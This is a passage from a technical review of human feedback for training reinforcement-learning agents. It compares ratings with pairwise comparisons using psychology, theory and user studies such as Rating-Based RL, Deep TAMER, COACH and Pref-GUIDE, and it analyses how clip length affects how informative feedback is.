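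Rating scales differ between people as well as over time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating, with five experts for each category of painting. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the rankings from comparisons reached 0.795 and those from ratings 0.697. The experts gave about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still scored higher when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

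Zhao and colleagues still needed ratings to turn the rankings into scores from 1 to 5, because comparisons don't show where on the scale a painting belongs. This matters less when training an agent whose attempts all last the same length of time, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best.

### The psychology of absolute judgement

Psychologists have studied both kinds of judgement for about a century. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that each item produces an impression on an internal scale, that the impression varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two items picks the one with the stronger impression. Shah and colleagues used this model with normally distributed variation, and so did the break-even calculation above. The Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same but uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one.

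George Miller pointed out in 1956 that people are bad at identifying items one at a time. Most listeners can tell apart two tones that are close in pitch, but they can reliably name only about six pitches, which is about 2.5 bits. Adding more tones doesn't raise this number. If judgements of quality have a similar limit, a score on a 100-point scale conveys far less than the theoretical 6.7 bits.

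*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews evidence that spacing tones further apart barely helps people identify them once they can distinguish neighbouring ones, and that practice helps only a little. People also make systematic errors that depend on the order of the items. They judge an item to be closer to the previous one than it is, and shift their answers slightly away from the items before that.

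Stewart and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have no lasting internal scale. Instead, a person judges how much the current item differs from the last one and adds this difference to what they know about the last one. In the experiments, the experimenter tells them the correct label after each answer. People who score an agent's clips aren't told the correct scores, so they presumably have even less to keep their scoring consistent.

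Other psychologists dispute this explanation. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) objects that the model predicts people's choices but not how long they take to make them. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two later experiments as evidence against it. But the order effects appear in a great many experiments, whatever causes them. If they carry over to clips, the same clip will get a different score after a good clip than after a bad one. Shuffling the clips stops the order effects from consistently favouring some clips, but the effects still add noise to the scores.

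### What a distorted scale costs the agent

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses mathematically how an agent learns from distorted scores. It studies a contextual bandit, a single-step decision problem in which the agent sees a situation, chooses an action and gets a reward. Here, the agent learns from a fixed set of human judgements.

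They assume that the person's average score for an action is a distorted version of its true reward, with the scores in the right order but possibly closer together than the rewards. In their main example, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's average score is the square of the reward. Actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average scores of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, so it takes many more noisy scores to tell which action is better.

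Ji and colleagues measure the agent's loss, which is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. With $n$ distorted scores spread evenly over all the actions, the worst-case loss in this example shrinks no faster than $1/n^{1/4}$. With $n$ undistorted comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss shrinks at about $1/n^{1/2}$. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many scores but only about 100 times as many comparisons. If the scores cover some actions only thinly, a standard cautious algorithm can fail to find the best action however many scores it gets.

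So comparisons are better when scores are badly distorted and comparisons are not. But this advantage comes from the assumption that people distort only their scores. Ji and colleagues therefore also analysed the case in which both kinds of answer have the same distortion. For a choice between two actions, they prove that:

$$\frac{n_{\text{scores}}}{n_{\text{comparisons}}}<0.25\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the scores, whose averages lie between 0 and 1. Scores need fewer answers than comparisons whenever $\sigma^2$ is 4 or less, so they need fewer even when their standard deviation is twice the length of the scale. If the standard deviation is half the length of the scale, scores need less than a sixteenth as many answers as comparisons. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have no provable advantage when both forms are equally biased and noisy.

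"Equally noisy" is a generous description of this result, because the model makes comparisons very unreliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing two actions whose values differ by 1 picks the wrong one 27% of the time. No two actions here differ by more than 1, so the error rate is at least 27% even when one action is perfect and the other is worthless. The workers in Shah's experiment who compared people's ages from photographs were wrong only 13% of the time, though few of those pairs can have been so extreme.

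Ji and colleagues suggest that people's comparisons are probably less biased and less noisy than their scores, because methods that use comparisons have worked so well in practice. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure anyone's answers. In their theorems, they also count the number of answers rather than the time people take to give them.

### Running a pilot

The advice from Shah and colleagues to measure the noise first is sensible, but it requires questions with known answers, which don't exist for a new behaviour such as a backflip. It also leaves out drift. A pilot that measures time, self-agreement and drift could work like this:

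1. Take about 40 clips from the beginning, middle and end of a trial run, so that they cover the range of behaviour people will see. Set ten of them aside as anchors, which people will judge several times.
2. Have the same people score clips and compare pairs, with half of them starting with each form. Shuffle the clips, and vary which one appears on the left.
3. Time each answer from when the clips appear until the person responds. Leave out practice questions and breaks. Use the mean rather than the median, because slow answers use up the budget too.
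4. Ask a quarter of the questions again at least 20 minutes later, swapping left and right in the comparisons. For comparisons, count how often people give the same answer. For scores, take the change from each clip's first score to its second. Half the variance of these changes is the noise variance of a single score. Self-agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since someone who always prefers the faster robot agrees with themselves perfectly even if speed is not the goal.
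5. Have people score the anchors at the start, middle and end of the session. If the average falls steadily from 7 to 5, the scale has drifted by 2 points. With clips in random order, this adds a variance of about $2^2/12$, or 0.33. Repeat some comparisons between anchors as well, because a consistent change in those answers means that the person's idea of good behaviour has changed.
6. Express the noise in both forms in the same units. Find pairs whose average scores, taken over everyone, differ by about one point, and count how often people pick the better clip. Under Thurstone's model, 76% means that the impressions behind the comparisons have a noise variance $s^2$ of 1. If $V$ is the variance of a score from noise and drift together, comparisons of similar clips are more efficient when

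$$\frac{\text{time per comparison}}{\text{time per score}}<1.27\,\frac{V}{s^2}$$

For example, if a score takes 8 seconds and a comparison takes 12, the ratio is 1.5. When the scores have a noise variance of 1 and no drift, the limit is 1.27, so scores are more efficient. The 2-point drift raises $V$ to 1.33 and the limit to 1.7, which makes comparisons more efficient.

This formula depends on Thurstone's model and applies only to clips of similar quality. If there is enough time, a more direct test is to spend an hour collecting each kind of answer, fit a reward model to each set, and see which model better predicts several careful judges' verdicts on new clips.

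## Ratings and running feedback tested on agents

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that people scored clips of simulated robots faster than they compared them, whereas people who judged paintings or legal documents were faster at comparing. They also trained agents on both kinds of feedback, with the same amount of human time for each, which the 2017 experiments had not done.

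### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose a person teaching Hopper to do a backflip sees one clip in which it falls over immediately and another in which it hops and then falls. They can say that the second is better, but not that both are bad. Calling it a tie doesn't help, because two excellent backflips would also be a tie. White and colleagues argue that this makes an agent taught by comparisons get stuck more easily. The person may keep preferring slightly better versions of the wrong behaviour, and the agent can't tell from their answers how far it is from the goal.

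A rating also relates a clip to every other rated clip. If a person rates 50 clips good and 50 bad, every good clip outranks every bad one, so 100 ratings order 2,500 pairs, while 100 comparisons directly order only 100. These pairs are not independent evidence, though. A hundred two-way answers carry at most 100 bits in either format, and one wrong rating puts about 50 pairs in the wrong order.

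### How rating classes become rewards

In White and colleagues' method, a person watches one clip and puts it in a class, such as bad, neutral or good. The algorithm then fits the reward model in four steps:

1. It adds up the predicted rewards in each rated clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled return of clip $\sigma$ is $\tilde R(\sigma)$.
2. It sorts the clips by rescaled return and sets boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. If the person called five of ten clips bad, the first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest returns. Strict and lenient raters therefore get different boundaries.
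3. It calculates how likely the person is to put each clip in each class.
4. It adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual ratings more probable, using a cross-entropy loss as for comparisons.

The probability that clip $\sigma$ goes into class $i$, out of $n$ classes numbered from 0, is:

$$Q_\sigma(i)=\frac{\exp\left(-k\,[\tilde R(\sigma)-B_i]\,[\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{i+1}]\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\exp\left(-k\,[\tilde R(\sigma)-B_j]\,[\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{j+1}]\right)}$$

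Here $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class. The number $k$ reflects how noisy the ratings are, and *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the rater's confidence. If the return lies between the two boundaries, the two square brackets have opposite signs, so the exponent is positive and the class is likely.

Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, $k$ is 30, and a clip has a rescaled return of 0.5. The formula gives an 87% chance of "neutral", 11% of "bad" and 2% of "good". A "neutral" rating from the person adds 0.14 to the loss, while a "bad" rating adds 2.24 and the algorithm lowers the clip's predicted rewards.

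With only two classes, the squared terms cancel and the formula becomes much simpler:

$$Q_\sigma(\text{good})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-k\,[\tilde R(\sigma)-B_1]\right)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a boundary in place of the second clip. A good-or-bad rating is in effect a comparison with a standard the person remembers.

The rescaling in the first step also limits what the algorithm can learn from the answer "both bad". Adding the same amount to every predicted reward changes nothing, so a bad rating only helps by placing a clip below others that the person rated higher. If every clip so far is bad, the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. White and colleagues acknowledge that both methods suffer when no clip shows good behaviour. Ratings still let the experimenters see that the agent is failing, which comparisons would not.

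Two later papers criticise the loss. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that it ignores the order of the classes and penalises only misclassification. This is only partly right, because the class boundaries are ordered, so the loss is larger when the rating is further from the predicted return. In the example above, a clip with a predicted return of 0.2 adds 4.2 to the loss if its rating is "neutral" and 13.2 if its rating is "good".

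*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* raises a more serious objection to the loss, which pulls clips of the same class towards the same return, although a person can call two clips good without thinking them equally good. The paper's algorithm, R4, needs no boundaries. It draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and averages the squared differences between each clip's rank and its class number. If clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 get the predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.67. R4 did better than White and colleagues' method when people rated clips for two robot tasks, although the results varied a lot between participants.

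### How many classes to offer

In the 2024 study, one author rated Half-Cheetah clips on scales with two to eight classes and trained three agents with each scale. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues explain that more classes usually help, but too many make it hard to give each one a meaning, and the ratings become inconsistent.

This is plausible, but one rater and three agents per scale are weak evidence. The drop from seven classes to eight is especially doubtful, since the two scales differ by only 0.2 bits. White and colleagues also tested a simulated rater that never made mistakes. On Walker, a two-legged robot, more classes helped, and ratings with five or six classes beat the same number of comparisons. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons, but adding more classes made the agents worse. Human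 confusion can't explain that decline. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the boundaries they gave the simulated rater, which divided the range of possible returns into equal parts.

### Half an hour of each

Twenty people who did not know the tasks took part in the user study. Seven taught Half-Cheetah to run, seven taught a snake-like robot called Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. The order of the two sessions was random, with a ten-minute break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

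| | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 8.7 | 14.03 |
| Seconds per answer | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Answers in 30 minutes | 261 | 421 |
| Clips shown in 30 minutes | 522 | 421 |

The last three rows follow from the first. People got through more clips when comparing, but gave fewer answers. The difference in speed was largest for Half-Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of very similar clips, so part of the extra time came from the choice of pairs.

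On average across all participants, the agents trained on ratings did about as well on Half-Cheetah as those trained on comparisons, and at least as well on Swimmer. Hopper's backflip has no true reward, so the researchers watched the best agent from each method. Both had learned the backflip, and the one trained on ratings looked more like what the researchers had in mind.

Ratings had a clearer lead in two other analyses, but neither is strong evidence. In one, White and colleagues kept only the top three participants in each task, because some people had done very badly on Half-Cheetah. One agent trained on ratings in that task ended with a reward below −10, while most of the others ended above 20. But picking the best three of seven after seeing the results can produce a lead by chance, and a teaching method must also work for people who misunderstand the task. In the other analysis,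 one of the authors trained a single agent with each method on each task. A single run can be misleading, and the author knew which method was new.

Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging than comparing, and felt they had done the task more successfully, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

The near-tie in learning is about what theory predicts. The break-even limit of 1.27 was for scores on a continuous scale. For good-or-bad ratings, the same model gives a limit of 2 when two nearly equal clips lie on the boundary between good and bad. When the clips lie on either side of the boundary, the limit is about 1.7 if people would rank them correctly 84% of the time, and 0.84 if they would do so 98% of the time. Comparisons in the study took 1.62 times as long as ratings, so neither method should have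 had a large advantage. A scale with more classes might have given ratings a large advantage, since two classes had been among the worst choices in the author's test.

White and colleagues also worry that people get tired over a longer session and may apply the scale less consistently. The classes also become unbalanced as the agent improves and most of its clips are good. If 90% of the ratings are the same, a two-class rating carries at most 0.47 bits instead of 1. R4 addresses this imbalance by changing the classes during training. It starts with fine distinctions between poor clips, merges those classes once better clips appear, and adds a new class when the agent's performance exceeds the top one.

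### Ratings and comparisons with simulated mistakes

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested ratings and comparisons on more tasks, but with simulated teachers. They used six walking, running or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. The teachers gave comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations (which the paper calls descriptions), and comparisons between such groups. For each kind of feedback, the researchers generated about 10,000 labels, fitted a reward model once, and used it to train agents.

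With perfect labels, descriptions generally did best, and other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The algorithm fitted the ratings by minimizing squared error, which had worked badly with exact totals in 2017. It may have done better here because of the ten-point scale.

At the speeds of White and colleagues' participants, people would have taken about 12 hours to give 10,000 ratings and about 19 hours to make 10,000 comparisons.

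Metz and colleagues added random noise to the judgements to imitate human error. The noise moved a rating to another point on the scale. It reversed a comparison if it changed which clip had the higher return, so most mistakes involved clips with similar returns. As the noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons matched the true reward less well, and both lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. Metz and colleagues do not identify either as more sensitive to noise than the other.

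The agents often performed well even when noise had made the reward model much less accurate, though Swimmer was more sensitive to noise than Hopper. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs of nearly equal clips. Accuracy was a poor guide to performance without noise too. On Ant, the learned rewards matched the true reward closely, but the agents did badly. On Humanoid, the match was less close, but some agents came near expert level. Measuring only how well a reward model predicts people's verdicts in a pilot can therefore lead to the wrong choice of format, so training a few agents is a safer test.

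These experiments can't show which format people handle better, because they used the same kind of noise to produce errors in both formats, as if people compared clips by silently scoring each one.

Comparisons did have one advantage, in that they still worked relatively well when Metz and colleagues reduced the number of labels, while ratings became noticeably worse. The researchers advise caution because they had set the rating scale using the full set of clips before removing any, which may have put ratings at a disadvantage.

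### Scoring an agent while it acts

A trainer can also score the agent as it acts, without stopping to watch clips. TAMER, which Knox and Stone tested on Tetris, worked this way, but its linear model of the trainer's approval could not learn from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and had nine people teach the agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images.

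Each person practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 feedback signals. The network could learn from so few because the researchers had already trained part of it, without human help, to summarise the screen in 100 numbers. The algorithm also stored every signal and reused it many times.

On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Standard reinforcement learning methods of the time failed to learn the game even after 50 to 100 million steps, and the original TAMER also failed to learn it within the 15 minutes.

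Bowling suits this kind of teaching well because each throw needs only a few decisions and the trainer sees the result within seconds. Most trainers waited for the pins to fall before responding, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The algorithm therefore applied each signal to everything the agent had done between about 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. When Warnell and colleagues concentrated the credit on more recent actions, the agents learned less. In practice, the trainers rated short clips, although they were supposed to score single moments, and the algorithm had to estimate where each clip began.

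### Scores depend on how good the agent already is

TAMER and Deep TAMER assume that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people don't score this way.

Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. Each was told that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third it always took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green squares. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50, for punishment, to 50, for praise.

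Everyone saw the same first step in the third round, but people scored it by whether it improved on their dog's earlier behavior. The average score was 9.8 from people who had been training a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog, and −10.8 from those with a good one.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves like these scores, the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

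$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the return it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action's advantage, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$, is about 1 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, because $V^\pi$ is then about 1, and about −1 if it nearly always takes the best, because $V^\pi$ is then about 3. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, which fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as the agent learns.

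An algorithm that treats such scores as fixed values can forget what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this using TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single press gave a lower score than the earlier burst, so the predicted value of staying still fell below that of driving forward.

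Their alternative, COACH, interprets a score $f$ as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to change the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each change. Any positive score makes the action more likely, and any negative score makes it less likely. One author used COACH to teach TurtleBot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that combined behaviours from earlier training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to Minecraft tasks, with an agent that learned from raw pixels.

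COACH has no reward model, so learning stops when the trainer leaves. Old scores are also hard to reuse, because each was relative to the agent's policy at the time. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform worse than it should even when the scores match the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges with scores of this kind and two others. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that some trainers mostly reward, some mostly punish and some hardly respond, and that the meaning of a trainer's silence depends on the instructions.

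As an agent improves during training, the people rating its clips probably all raise their standards in the same way, so adding more raters would not average out the drift in their ratings.

### Turning running scores into comparisons

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers score the agent continuously by moving the mouse over a panel, so every decision the agent makes gets a value. The algorithm adds this value to any reward from the task itself. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the trainer's scores, and it supplies them after the trainer leaves.

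Fifty people with no experience of the tasks trained agents to bowl, to find a treasure in a maze and to catch an opponent in hide-and-seek. Agents trained with ten minutes of human scoring had a success rate up to 30% higher than agents trained on the task reward alone. The study didn't test clip comparisons, so it doesn't show what they would have achieved in the same time.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the scores of the same 50 people. Most of them scored similar-looking moments inconsistently. In examples from one evaluator, the person gave very different scores to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. Ji and Chen think people's expectations had changed. Someone may at first approve of an agent wandering around the maze, then disapprove later when they expect it to head for the treasure. Some of the differences may be justified, though, because the evaluators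 had seen what led up to each moment, which the three frames that Ji and Chen matched do not show.

Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standards hardly change within a few seconds. It turns the scores into comparisons as follows:

1. Take ten consecutive scores, which cover 5 seconds.
2. Pair each of the ten moments with every other, which makes 45 pairs, and treat the moment with the higher score as preferred.
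3. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, record a tie.
4. Move the window along and repeat, then fit a reward model to all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a person scores a better kind of move 0.6 and a worse kind 0.2 in the second minute, then becomes stricter and scores them 0.1 and −0.3 by the ninth. If the agent makes the worse move mostly early and the better one mostly late, a model fitted to the scores learns values near 0.2 for the worse move and 0.1 for the better one, which is the wrong order. Comparing the two moves within the same time window ranks them correctly.

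Ten minutes of feedback gives about 1,200 scores, which make almost 11,000 different pairs. The pairs contain no more information than the scores. Using them removes the drift, but also loses the comparison between early and late behaviour.

Ji and Chen used these reward models to continue training the agents after the human feedback ended. With feedback from the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, the new agents beat GUIDE's in all three tasks. With feedback from all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's at finding the treasure. The conversion can't correct scores that are already unreliable within 5 seconds. Removing either the window or the ties made the agents worse.

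The best results came from letting the reward models of all 50 people vote on each pair. In both maze tasks, agents trained on these votes beat agents trained on an expert-designed reward. But ten minutes from each of 50 people adds up to more than 8 hours, so this result is weak evidence of how much an agent can learn from each minute of human time.

In both R4 and Pref-GUIDE, people give ratings and the algorithm uses only how the ratings rank. Someone designing a study can therefore choose the question that people answer most easily and decide separately how the algorithm should use the answers.

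### When a rating is the better question

Ratings save the most time over comparisons when the clips are long. If a run lasts 60 seconds and the decision takes 3, a rating takes 63 seconds and a comparison of two runs, shown one after the other, takes 123. With 2-second clips, the times are 5 and 7 seconds.

Ratings also work well when the standard is a fact about the clip, such as whether the robot dropped the cup, because people are less likely to change such a standard as the agent improves. Ratings are also useful when a physical robot is acting in front of the trainer, since there may be no second clip to compare with. If the experimenters need to know whether the agent is good enough to stop training, they have to ask for a rating at some point.

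Comparisons become more useful later in training, when most clips are similar and people's expectations have risen. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to learn roughly what is good, then using comparisons to refine the reward model, though they have not tested this. The share of clips that get the same rating can indicate when to switch. If a comparison takes 1.62 times as long as a good-or-bad rating, it can provide at most 0.62 bits in the time one rating takes. The most a rating can provide falls below that once about 85% of clips get the same rating.

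## Single state, clip or whole run: choosing the length

Whether people compare or rate, the experimenters have to decide how much of the agent's behaviour each answer covers. Longer segments make small differences easier to see because the differences add up, but they take longer to watch and make credit assignment harder. The best length depends on how good and bad behaviour differ in the task, and on whether the scarce resource is answers, frames or viewing time.

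### A steady difference

Suppose one clip is better than another by the same amount $d$ at every step, as when one robot runs slightly faster throughout. Over $k$ steps the returns differ by $kd$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the better clip with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-kd}}$$

As in the break-even calculation, the Fisher information in the answer is the square of the rate at which $p$ changes with $d$, divided by $p(1-p)$. The rate is $k\,p(1-p)$, so:

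$$I(k)=\frac{[k\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=k^2\,p(1-p)$$

Making the clips longer raises $k^2$ but lowers $p(1-p)$, because people become almost certain to pick the better clip. With $d=0.1$ the formula gives these values:

| Steps per clip | Chance of picking the better clip | Information per answer | Information per 100 frames watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.25 | 12 |
| 5 | 62% | 5.9 | 59 |
| 15 | 82% | 34 | 112 |
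| 25 | 92% | 44 | 88 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 17 | 17 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.45 | 0.23 |

One comparison of 25-step clips gives about as much information about $d$ as 176 comparisons of single steps. With 100 answers, the standard error of the estimate of $d$ would be about 0.2 for single steps, which is twice $d$ itself, and about 0.015 for 25-step clips.

Each answer gives the most information when the clip length $k$ is about $2.4/d$, where $d$ is the difference between the clips per step. That is 24 steps here, but it would be 120 steps if the clips differed by only 0.02 per step and two or three if they differed by 1. Longer clips become more useful as the agent improves and its attempts grow more alike.

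Random answers make long clips less informative. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the peak in information falls to 27 and moves to 20 steps. At 50 steps, the information drops from 17 to 1.7. When the better clip is chosen almost every time, the only evidence of how much better it is comes from the rare times the worse clip is chosen, and most of those choices are now accidents.

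Viewing time changes the best length only a little in this example. If people need two seconds to orient themselves for each pair and then watch both clips at once, at 15 steps per second, the length that gives the most information per minute is 21 steps instead of 24.

In the example, lengthening the clips up to 15 steps also increases the information per frame. However, longer clips provided less information per frame in the 2017 experiments, probably because real clips don't differ by the same amount at every step.

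### When only some steps matter

The factor $k^2$ appears because every step in the example provides evidence about the same number. If the algorithm is estimating the reward of one particular step, a longer clip doesn't help, because the information about that reward is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 however long the clip is.

The other steps in a clip can also make the important one harder to detect. Suppose one clip contains a good move whose reward is 1 higher than that of the corresponding move in the other clip. A person who sees only these two moves picks the good one 73% of the time. Now add 24 steps to each clip, and let the difference in reward between the clips at each added step be random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The person now picks the clip with the good move only about 63% of the time. Detecting the preference for that move then takes roughly three times as many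 answers, unless the reward model already predicts the rewards of the other steps accurately.

Clips work better for running than for tasks like grasping a cup. Good running depends on speed and posture throughout, while one moment decides whether a grasp succeeds. In a grasping task, an agent would learn more from a short clip around the grasp than from a longer one that also covers the approach.

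*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four ways of dividing the credit among the steps of five-step clips, all of which fit the person's answer equally well. The agent usually trains on the predicted value of each step, so it learns from whichever division the network happens to produce.

Their method avoids dividing the credit. It adds up the predicted advantages of all the steps in a clip, and trains the policy to imitate every action in that clip with a weight of

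$$w=\exp\left(\frac{\hat A(\sigma)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\hat A(\sigma)$ is the clip's total and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best clips. If $\lambda$ is 1, a clip with a total 2 points higher counts 7.4 times as much. A bad action in a good clip gets the same weight as the good actions around it, so the method relies on that action also turning up in worse clips. Taranovic and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with labels from a simulated teacher that knew the true rewards or values.

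Shortening the clips is the simpler remedy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences between whole runs, and acknowledges that this made credit assignment harder and that shorter clips would solve the problem.

Some evidence suggests that shortening clips makes feedback only slightly less useful. In an experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different priorities, each teacher answered 300 questions about clips of 50 steps, 35 steps or one step. Longer clips worked somewhat better, possibly because they gave more context, but the agent still learned from single steps. Since the 50-step clips contained 50 times as much footage as single steps, this result favours long clips only if answers are scarce and footage is not.

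### Thumbs up or down for each piece of a run

When people compare two clips, their answers become predictable if the clips differ a lot, but thumbs up or down ratings of single clips can become predictable even if all the clips are nearly the same.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study the choice of length mathematically. They cut every run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal pieces. A simulated judge gives each piece a thumbs up or down, with the chance of a thumbs up given by the logistic function of the piece's return. They measure regret, the total reward the agent loses over all its runs compared with the best policy.

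Their Theorem 4.1 gives an algorithm whose regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The remaining factors grow much more slowly with the length of the pieces. Theorem 4.2 shows that no algorithm can do much better. On some tasks, after enough runs, the regret of every algorithm is at least proportional to

$$\exp\left[\left(\tfrac12-c_0\right)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right]\sqrt{|S||A|\,mK}$$

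Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of runs, and $c_0$ can be any small positive number. For runs of 100 steps with $r_{\max}=0.5$, the exponential factor in the first theorem is about 72 billion if the judge gives one verdict per run. It falls to 148 if the judge instead rates each run in five pieces, to 3.5 with 20 pieces, and to 1.3 with a verdict on every step.

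This happens because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose one policy earns 0.5 at every step and a slightly worse one earns 0.495. Over 100 steps their returns are 50 and 49.5, and both get a thumbs up practically every time, so the verdicts can't be used to tell them apart. Over four steps the returns are 2 and 1.98, and the chances of a thumbs up are 88.1% and 87.9%, a tiny difference that can be detected with enough verdicts.

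Du and colleagues tested this on a small artificial task with nine states and five actions. The agent made 30,000 runs of 100 steps each, and they repeated the experiment 20 times for each number of pieces. Regret rose very steeply as they reduced the number of pieces from 20 to one.

They held the number of runs constant, so cutting each run into 20 pieces also meant collecting 20 times as many verdicts. One can convert their lower limit into answers by asking how many verdicts the agent needs to bring its average loss per run down to a given level. Ignoring $c_0$, the number is proportional to:

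$$m^2\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right)$$

With the same values of $H$ and $r_{\max}$, the number of verdicts needed is smallest when the run is split into 25 pieces of four steps. Single steps need 3.6 times as many, ten-step pieces 3.2 times as many, and 20-step pieces about 119 times as many. The calculation is rough because it uses a limit for especially hard tasks, but it again puts the best length between a single step and a whole run.

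The exponential penalty depends on the judge applying a fixed standard. If people raise their standards as the agent improves, as White and colleagues' method allows, their verdicts stay mixed for longer. Comparisons avoid the problem in a different way, because someone comparing the two whole runs above chooses between 50 and 49.5, and picks the better one 62% of the time. Long items are therefore much more practical for comparing similar runs than for judging each run yes or no.

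Du and colleagues found a different result for numerical scores. They analysed a judge who reports the sum of the rewards in each piece, with independent random noise at every step. The best possible regret is then proportional to $\sqrt{HK}$, whatever the number of pieces, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total for a 100-step run has a standard deviation of 10. Scoring all 100 steps separately and adding up the scores gives the same standard deviation, so the extra answers don't make the estimate of the run's return more precise. In a smaller test with 1,000 runs, regret rose only slightly with the length of the pieces.

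Asking for one total per run could therefore save many answers, but people can't really give such totals. Someone who scores a run from 1 to 10 has to reduce a long series of good and bad moments to one of ten scores, and the theorem does not account for the resulting error.

### A fixed budget of frames

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying held the amount of footage constant instead of the number of runs. Their method compares clips and changes the policy directly, without a reward model. Their analysis discounts later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so a reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one.

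They assume that the teacher judges both the rewards in a clip and the end value, meaning how well the agent is likely to do after the clip stops. The teacher would then prefer a clip of a robot walking towards a door to one of a robot walking away, even if neither robot reaches the door. The teacher's estimate of the end value can be wrong by up to $\nu$.

Their Proposition 1 concerns the error in estimating the policy's value from clips of $L$ steps, when the clips contain $N$ frames in total. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

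$$\text{error}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

The square root grows with $L$ because an average over fewer clips is less reliable. The last term shrinks with $L$ because discounting reduces the effect of a wrong guess about what happens after a long clip.

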